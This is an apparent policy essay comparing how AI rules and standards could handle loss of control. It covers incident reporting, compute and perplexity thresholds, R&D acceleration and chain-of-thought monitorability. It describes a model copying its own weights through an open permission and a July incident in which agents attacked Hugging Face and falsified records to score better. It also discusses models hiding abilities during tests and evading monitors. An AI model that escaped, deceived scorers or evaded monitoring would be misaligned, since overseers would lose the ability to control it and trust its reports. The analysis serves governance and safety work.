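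California's law is stronger than the Code on models that companies use internally. A large developer's framework must cover the risk that such a model will circumvent oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Both requirements cover only catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

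California's law may also cover few models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by a Washington think tank, cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026. Only three models on Epoch's list were trained with more than 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About 15 more were between 10^25 and 10^26, which puts them within the EU's presumption but outside California's law. Developers often keep their training figures private, so outside estimates may miss models. If the estimates are roughly right, the EU's threshold captures about six times as many models as California's.

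New York's law began as a more demanding bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments of March 2026 brought it closer to California's law, but some differences remain. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points to the 72-hour deadline for disclosing incidents, a fifth of the time California allows. The law firm Davis Polk notes that a new office in the Department of Financial Services will share enforcement with the Attorney General. Repeat violations can cost $3 million, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*.

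New York's new office can also write detailed rules. This could matter more than the shorter deadline, because the office can correct a vague requirement without waiting for the legislature.

### An escaped model under two laws

The EU Code and SB 53 both name loss of control, and both can require a developer to report the removal of a model's weights. Applying them to the same model would still lead to different conclusions.

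Suppose a model above both compute thresholds finds a permission that someone left open and copies its own weights to a rented server. Engineers discover the copy a week later and delete it, and nobody is hurt. This would be a serious cybersecurity breach under the European Commission's Code, which explicitly includes a model's "self-exfiltration". The company would have to send a first report within five days of learning that the model was involved.

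In California the company would probably have nothing to report. Under California law, the removal of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the same condition applies to loss of control. Another category requires no injury but covers only a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It would not cover a model that merely used an open permission, because that model would not have deceived anyone.

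The July attack shows how this difference matters in practice. Cyberattacks are among the incidents that signatories must report to the EU within five days, and some of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available. OpenAI connected its alarm to the intrusion on July 20, so a signatory in its position would probably have had to report to the AI Office by July 25. In California, OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to report the attack, because nobody was injured and the agents' falsified records were meant for an automated scorer. New York's law was not yet in force.

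Under both regimes, the reporting period also begins only when the company learns of the incident. In July, the company found out a week after Hugging Face did. A company with slow monitoring therefore has longer to report, so a reporting deadline is of limited use without a limit on how long detection may take.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a legal comparison by Gomez and colleagues (2026) that found further gaps in the EU and Californian incident rules. Neither set of rules has a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, a duty to report near misses, or a faster route for harm that may be irreversible. All three would be useful for loss of control, which could develop through a series of small events before an irreversible one.

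### China and the Seoul commitments

China's framework names loss of control as a risk and recommends keeping people able to intervene, but it is guidance with no penalties. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes the country's domestic standards work as focused on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and content security, and mentions a draft standard for tests that a generative model must pass before registration. So China was willing to test models before release, but mainly for the content they generate.

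Some Chinese experts and companies now support measures closer to the EU's. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) has contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Huawei and several foreign universities. For risks that may be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting capability thresholds in advance, and keeping the ability to take over, roll back or shut down a system. It sets no compute threshold, and it considers misuse, false information and attacks on critical systems more pressing than loss of control. The report states that it does not represent any country's position, so it is evidence of what Chinese specialists will endorse, but not of what Beijing would require.

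The Seoul commitments have the widest reach across rival countries, because their signatories include the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, as well as the leading American companies. Signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chooses the risks and thresholds for itself, and no one has authority to decide whether it has complied. CSIS cites a public tracker that gave Anthropic a B– for its compliance and the other leading developers a C or worse.

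### How far the rules agree

CSIS compared nine frameworks as they stood in June 2026: six US state bills, the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. Four measures appeared in all of them. Developers must have a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them. The frameworks differ over which companies and models they cover, which risks count and how much harm makes a risk catastrophic.

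This agreement is useful to anyone drafting a shared standard, but it is weaker evidence than nine independent choices would be. CSIS found that the same companies, researchers and campaigners had helped shape many of the texts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, publicly supported an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, and then chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU Code. The sample includes no Chinese rules, and CSIS describes the common measures as the minimum that everyone involved could accept.

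California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, a measure that bears directly on loss of control. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024, and CSIS found no such duty in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan. Legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to both SB 53 and the RAISE Act but later removed it, although Illinois's recently approved bill retains it.

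Schwab and colleagues studied twenty "AI middle powers", jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how people use frontier models. They counted the EU as one of the twenty. They read the primary legal texts, recorded each relevant provision separately, and noted where a jurisdiction had none. The provisions fell into four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting certain practices and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents.

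By July 30, 2026, sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three areas, and eleven had provisions in all four. Only five had more than one provision in every area, and only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no middle power that legally required a model's developer to evaluate it. The middle powers' prohibitions were also nearly four times as likely to concern what someone does with a system as what the system can do. Prohibitions on use can be enforced only after somebody misuses a system, so a regulator relying on them has little to act on in a loss of control, which may involve no misuse.

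The World Internet Conference reached a compatible result with a different method, rating 24 countries on 22 indicators using public information up to August 31, 2026. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Who writes technical standards

Laws of this kind rely heavily on general terms such as "appropriate" and "state of the art". Several kinds of organisation write technical standards, which can spell out what those terms require.

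The main international standards body for AI is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which are both private organisations. Each country sends one delegation, usually from its national standards body, and each delegation has an equal vote. Members propose a project, experts draft the text, and the delegations comment and vote until they reach consensus. In August 2024 SC 42 had 39 participating members, 31 published standards and 35 in development, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. Most of the standards covered terminology and general risk management, not frontier models. The paper also warns that national bodies often lack deep expertise in AI and may depend on companies for it.

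The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write "harmonised" standards. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The current harmonised standards for AI cover high-risk systems rather than frontier models, and they are late. The Commission first asked for them in 2023, and the European Union gave the delay as one reason for its 2026 amendments.

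In June 2026, ANSI, the national body that accredits US standards developers, announced a project aimed directly at frontier models in *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) is to write a framework for managing the risks unique to frontier AI, with participants from industry, government, universities and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include leading developers, is a prominent supporter. The announcement cites cyber and biological threats as examples but does not mention loss of control, so people who want the standard to cover it have reason to take part.

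An INCITS standard would be voluntary, but California's SB 53 could make it binding on some developers. The law requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, and penalises them for not following those frameworks. A company that wrote the standard into its framework would therefore be legally required to follow it.

Government testers cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network develops and compares ways of testing models. It does not issue formal standards but can influence them. Under the EU Code, companies must take account of relevant information from the network when identifying risks, if the AI Office has endorsed the network for that purpose.

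### Drafting time and model releases

ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, and committees typically revise one every five years. Frontier models change much faster. When the EU published its Code in July 2025, the Code's chairs gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of the most advanced models. A year later GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, and by late September 2026 OpenAI had finished GPT-6.1 Astra. An ISO standard proposed in July 2025 would probably not be published until 2028.

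The Code took only nine months because the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting and did not need the agreement of national delegations. This speed allowed the part of the AI Act that relied on the Code to go ahead on time, while the part that relied on formal standards had to be postponed. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's text, the chairs recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases, but even two years is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

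A slow committee could reasonably write a rule that a named person must be able to stop a training run, because that rule would make sense for almost any model. But a list of tests for whether a model can escape its sandbox may be out of date within months. A shared standard could therefore put the lasting duties in a formal document and refer to a separate list of tests that a smaller technical body updates.

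### Three models for government safety institutes

Government AI safety institutes are candidates for that smaller body, since they employ technical experts and do not sell models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groups of countries through which the institutes could help write standards. It rates each group for responsiveness (how fast it could write and revise standards), legitimacy (how widely others would accept them) and expertise.

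| Who takes part | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the US, UK, EU and Japan | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents and recovering from them |
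| All countries, through SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

The Seoul Declaration was an agreement between governments, separate from the companies' commitments. Its signatories have broadly similar values, so the paper suggests they could agree on thresholds. But thresholds that leave out Chinese developers would not contain a race that includes them. The US–China option would cover the countries where most frontier developers work, but the politics would be harder, so the paper proposes less contentious subjects such as incident response. In SC 42, the institutes would only advise their national delegations.

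The ratings are the paper's judgements, and the politics have changed since 2024. Even then, the paper warned that most institutes would need a broader mandate and more staff to write standards. According to CSIS, the US government has since turned towards deregulation, and both the American and British institutes have dropped "safety" from their names. Although political support for binding rules has weakened, the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has gained access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI through agreements to test them before release.

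The three options can work together. The paper proposes that a small group of institutes draft a standard quickly and then submit it to SC 42 for wider adoption. For loss of control, measurement methods look like the easiest place to start, because countries could agree on how to test whether a model evades monitoring without first agreeing on how much evasion is too much.

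## What should trigger the requirements?

Besides specifying how to test a model, a standard must define what triggers its stricter requirements. Ideally, the trigger would come before a system is dangerous, and an outsider could check whether a developer had reached it. Existing laws mostly use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Companies and their critics have suggested three alternatives: what the model can do in tests, how well it predicts text, and how much AI is speeding up the research that leads to the next model.

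### Training compute

Engineers estimate the compute for the main stage of training by multiplying the model's number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it is trained on, then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens needs about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

A developer knows this figure roughly before training starts, because it has to reserve the computers. An outsider can check it against records of which chips ran and for how long, which a cloud provider may also hold. Governments could also count chips. The measure works just as well for a model that never leaves the company, like the one behind most of the July attack.

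A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as developers find ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates this improvement at about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations, California's threshold, would take about 1.7 × 10^25 operations a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 a year after that. After about 15 months, a developer could match that model while staying below even the EU's threshold.

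A training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations already misses some of the most capable models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026), reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. It adds that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high, so outsiders without access to company records can't reliably tell which models fall below the threshold.

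A regulator could divide the threshold by six every year to keep it at the same level of capability. After three years it would be about 4.6 × 10^23, low enough to cover many organisations far from the frontier. The sixfold figure is also an average of past progress, and a single breakthrough could suddenly make it wrong.

A developer could get under the threshold by splitting one large project into several runs and reporting each separately, or by training a small model on a larger model's answers without counting the operations that produced them. A standard can close such loopholes by counting everything that contributed to a model, as California does for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But it can't close the biggest loophole, which is that a developer can legitimately stay under the threshold by finding a more efficient method.

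### Tested capabilities

Testing what a model can do avoids the efficiency problem, since the result doesn't depend on how much computing went into the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers do this for biological weapons. They ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with a model and some without, and measure how much the model raises the success rate.

Small trials can leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose the threshold is an increase of 25 percentage points in novices' success rate, and that 2 of 20 novices succeed without the model while 8 of 20 succeed with it. The measured increase is 30 points, but the margin of error is about 25 points either way, so the developer could argue that the true increase is below the threshold and a critic could argue that it is far above.

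General capability is easier to track. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score, using a method that examiners developed to compare students who took different exams. In a simple version, the chance that a model of ability *C* passes a test of difficulty *D* is 1 / (1 + e^−(C − D)). A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time, and one whose ability is two units higher passes 88% of the time. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the method can score a model that has taken only some of the tests. But a high score doesn't show whether the model can escape a sandbox or deceive a monitor, so a standard on loss of control would need separate tests for those abilities.

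Outside testers can repeat a capability test if the developer gives them the model without its public safeguards. They also have to try hard to draw out the model's full abilities, because a developer that wants to stay under a threshold benefits from a weak result and could give the model poor tools or too little time. The model could also hold back if it recognises that it is being tested, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects such awareness to increase.

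The timing of these tests is the more serious weakness for loss of control. A developer can run them only on a model that already exists, and the July attack happened during a capability test. A standard that relied on the tests would have to require strong isolation before the first one, when nobody knew the result yet.

### Perplexity

OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, is available earlier. The better a model predicts text, the lower its perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token in a text and combines the results:

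perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the model gave the four tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The average of the natural logarithms is about −1.04, so the perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.83. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between 2.83 equally likely options. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

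Researchers often report the number before the last step, 1.04 in this example, which they call log-perplexity or loss. It measures the model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning has taught it to solve problems or behave like an assistant.

In November 2026, OpenAI published its models' log-perplexity scores going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is what to track. He acknowledged that publishing the scores would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

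According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. That range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, meaning the model is as unsure about each token as someone guessing a coin toss.

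*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal, under which developers would agree on a limit "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. More limits would follow. Pachocki considers it an advantage that the measure works regardless of how much of the research AI systems do.

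The choice of the first limit could matter very soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's scores and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one, which is hardly enough time to negotiate a standard.

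That projection may be too steep. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the fast decline was partly catching up and needn't continue. Either way, a standard based on perplexity would have to allow for such jumps.

### Comparing scores between companies

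Perplexity depends on the text as well as the model. Predicting a shopping list is harder than predicting the alphabet, and a model trained on the text may have memorized it. Scores are therefore comparable only if every developer uses the same text and none of their models was trained on it. OpenAI used a sample of its own code. Anthropic responded on December 4 with the scores of its Claude models, but each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared.

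Models also split text into tokens differently. In the example above, the model gave the whole text a probability of 1 in 64. If a second model gave the text the same probability but split it into six tokens instead of four, its perplexity would be 2 instead of 2.83, so it would look much closer to a limit despite predicting the text no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an uncorrected limit would be stricter for Anthropic. Several OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to adjust for, and they are right, because a tester can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

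Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, think the shared text would also be fairly easy to arrange and that a reasonable third party could make one (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). The third party would have to keep the text secret and replace it from time to time, because a developer could otherwise train on it or deliberately avoid anything like it.

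### What perplexity misses

Reinforcement learning now accounts for much of what models can do, and it doesn't show up in the perplexity of the raw model. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, sets OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
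| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which was considerably more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A trigger based on perplexity might not have fired at any point while models learned to reason at length and act as agents. He still thinks perplexity is a useful measure and wants every frontier developer to publish it.

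Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, and the agents in the July attack were trying to get a better result from an automated scorer. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

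A model's skill at prediction may not indicate how dangerous it is, even where it indicates general ability. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that perplexity can't be used to predict what an agent will do once it has a password to a real system. He would test how models behave in isolated environments, including whether they respect the limits on their permissions. Pachocki concedes part of this, since he lists the gap between perplexity and practical tests among the proposal's problems and says he doesn't know which capabilities will appear at the next level. This uncertainty could be a reason for a limit on perplexity, because nobody can write a test for a capability nobody has foreseen, but it also makes any particular limit hard to defend.

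The measures conflict even for the recent past. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's perplexity data break sharply from their earlier trend, while two capability indices do not. METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models use additional output, such as longer reasoning.

### Gaming a perplexity limit

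Developers normally want low perplexity, but a limit on perplexity would give them a reason to make their models look less capable than they are. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a company could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on normal text would be infinite and it would pass no matter where the limit was set.

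Nobody would fall for that trick, but subtler versions probably exist. To catch these, an auditor would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Some cases would be ambiguous. A company might have good technical reasons to switch to a method that predicts several tokens at once, and its old and new scores would then not be comparable. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most alternatives, though he agrees deliberate sabotage would be easy.

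Larsen and colleagues are more concerned that, while companies wait, researchers would keep discovering better methods without using them in a large run. If the limit was then relaxed, or one company broke it, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without it. Someone could also steal the unused methods. The three authors still support a limit, preferably with restrictions on the research itself, because even a temporary delay provides more time and a first standard can be improved. They think egregious cheating would most likely be noticed, but they want an independent adjudicator, which Pachocki's proposal lacks.

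### The speed of AI research

The remaining candidate is how much AI speeds up AI research. The fear is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems, which then do the research even faster. People might lose the ability to direct this process long before any single model crossed a fixed threshold.

Amodei wants legislation to include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He lists these separately from pacing the frontier in general, so they target the feedback loop rather than every improvement in AI. One way to set such a limit is a compulsory delay. Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in its research, which is a small example of such a delay.

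Suppose each new model does the research that leads to the next. If a generation takes 90 days, a 14-day wait makes the cycle about 16% longer. If AI has shortened a generation to a week, the same wait triples it. However fast the research became, the wait would limit it to 26 generations a year. The delay therefore slows research little while people do most of the work, and slows it most when the loop is fastest, which is when a speed limit is needed. Larsen and colleagues point out a drawback, which is that delays let the company accumulate capable models that it could suddenly put to use.

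A delay could apply to everyone from the start. Stricter requirements could begin once research reached a certain speed, such as twice the historical rate, but somebody would have to measure that speed. The easiest method, asking staff how much AI helps them, is probably also the worst. Anthropic surveyed its employees for its February 2026 risk report, and METR (2026) found that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

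The share of code that AI writes is also misleading. If researchers spend half their time on code and the other half on work that AI can't speed up, even instant coding only doubles their output.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure the speed so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it. METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

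METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It based this on scores on Anthropic's capability index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

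The staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A compute threshold would therefore not have detected the change. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. This is plausible, but it creates a problem for a public standard, because the best evidence that a company is accelerating may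 also show others how to do it. METR could still disclose that material had been redacted and describe it in general terms. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion.

An earlier disagreement shows how much could depend on who measures the speed-up from AI. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged that the speed-up was significant but put it at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which called it plausible that the overall speed-up had exceeded that factor. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic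 risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a standard would have to specify in advance how to treat uncertain estimates. METR's figure of 1.9 would trigger the requirements if they began when the upper end of the range passed 2, but not if they began when the best estimate did. For loss of control, using the upper end seems better because it gives a company that wants to avoid the requirements a reason to supply more evidence instead of less.

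People also dispute what caused the acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the later doubling may have happened because Anthropic made the same change in training methods a year later, and AI may have contributed less than METR believes. METR itself thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

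A trigger meant to catch recursive self-improvement specifically can't work until this dispute is settled, but if the aim is to keep safety work up with capabilities, the total speed of progress is enough, whatever causes it. Total speed is also much easier to measure, which makes it the better choice for a first standard. A company could still influence the result by choosing its baseline, since later progress looks faster when compared with an unusually slow period and slower when compared with a fast one. The standard should therefore set the baseline for everyone.

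### Using several triggers

A standard can use more than one measure. Kaplan wants to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating research, and to share data with OpenAI and others. Larsen and colleagues would make perplexity one part of a larger system, and Pachocki's wording allows for "other measurements".

If the requirements apply only when a developer has crossed every threshold, it can escape them by manipulating whichever measure is easiest to manipulate. If crossing any one threshold is enough, the developer must stay below all of them to avoid the requirements, but there will be more false alarms. These are tolerable if the first requirement is easy to meet. Crossing a compute threshold might oblige a developer only to register the training run and isolate the model, while a worrying result on a capability test or a sharp rise in research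 speed would trigger more demanding safeguards.

### Limits that move

Altman and Brockman want "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called this OpenAI's fancy way of saying there are no limits. His objection has force because if a company can raise a limit whenever it gets close, the limit will never stop it. Several companies had already weakened or withdrawn their promises to pause.

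According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI wants adjustable limits so that they could loosen as people become more confident in safety, security and alignment techniques, and as human capabilities grow. A practical reply to Downes is also that a fixed limit would soon be wrong. California's threshold of 10^26 operations already misses leading models, and a perplexity limit set in 2023 would not have accounted for reinforcement learning. A fixed limit might also block systems that people had since learned to control, and companies would then press to abolish it.

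These are good arguments for revising limits, but they leave open who should revise them. They also support different changes. A compute threshold has to fall over time to keep representing the same level of capability, while OpenAI expects its limits on capability to rise. A rule that allowed updates for technical reasons could easily become a way to permit more powerful systems. A standard could prevent this by handling the two kinds of change separately. A technical body could correct the measurement as often as necessary, but the level of capability that the limit represents would stay the same until developers had met conditions written in advance.

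Downes is right about the proposal in its present form. It names no first threshold. It also leaves open how a developer would pass one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis on ai-today.org. The decisive detail would be whether the old limit stays in force until the parties agree on a new one. If it does, a developer that wants to go further has to persuade the others rather than just wait for the limit to lapse.

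## What would a developer have to show before going further?

OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, according to Constantin, but it has not specified what evidence would be enough. Developers could agree to stop at a perplexity of 2 and still disagree about whether a monitor that catches 95% of bad behaviour is good enough for them to continue.

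Monitoring helps only if someone can act on an alarm, so a standard could also require tests of the model's behaviour, security for its weights, limits on its use inside the company, a tested ability to shut it down, a response plan and incident reports.

### Monitorability

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), also from AISI, gives a more testable definition, that an agent is monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it when it does something undesirable. The monitor, often another AI model, can read the agent's actions, such as the commands it runs, and its chain of thought, the reasoning the agent writes out as it works.

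A monitor reading the agents' chains of thought in July might have raised an alarm before the agents reached Hugging Face, since many of them wrote that the attack was outside their task. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warned that the ability to monitor chains of thought may be fragile and recommended that developers consider how their design decisions affect it.

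A model could defeat this kind of monitor by planning without writing anything down, or by writing something misleading. OpenAI therefore measures how well its models solve problems without written reasoning, and how well they can control what they write when they reason. In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that frontier models were generally poor at controlling their written reasoning, which was reassuring.

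The outlook had worsened by November. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can both increase a model's control over its chain of thought, while lower perplexity and some architectural changes improve its unwritten reasoning. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. AISI has tracked similar properties while testing models before release, and Taylor and colleagues report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI anticipated.

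These findings justify a perplexity limit more specifically than Pachocki's general argument about intelligence does. As perplexity falls, a model can do more of its thinking where a monitor can't read it. But reinforcement learning and architecture also affect how easy a model is to monitor. Monitorability therefore needs its own test, because a model could comply with a perplexity limit and still become harder to monitor.

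A developer can test a monitor by deliberately making a model misbehave in some runs, mixing these with ordinary runs, and counting how many of the bad runs the monitor catches. Suppose it catches 96% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary ones. If 100 runs in a million contain real misbehaviour, the monitor catches 96 of them but also raises about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, and tired reviewers could easily dismiss a real one. The standard for passing would have to specify a detection rate, a false-alarm rate and how soon a person must look at each alarm.

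Companies can already measure some of this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model, has one section on monitorability in ordinary conditions, another on monitorability when the model is trying to evade the monitor, and a third on AISI's evaluation. Developers lack a common set of tests and a pass mark. They would also need a rule against training a model to produce chains of thought that the monitor rates highly, because that could raise the score while making the monitor less useful.

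### How many clean tests are enough?

A behaviour test puts a model in a situation where it could do something wrong and records what the model does. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra covered whether it respects warnings, how it behaves when its search tool is broken, and whether it declines to exploit a honeypot, a temptation that testers plant.

A model that passes every test may still fail occasionally in use. If it fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

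(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if the model fails once.

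A rate of 1 in 10,000 may also be too high. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in July, so even at that rate a few would probably fail. The July agents recruited each other through a message board. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. At $5 each, these would cost $15 million, which a frontier developer could afford.

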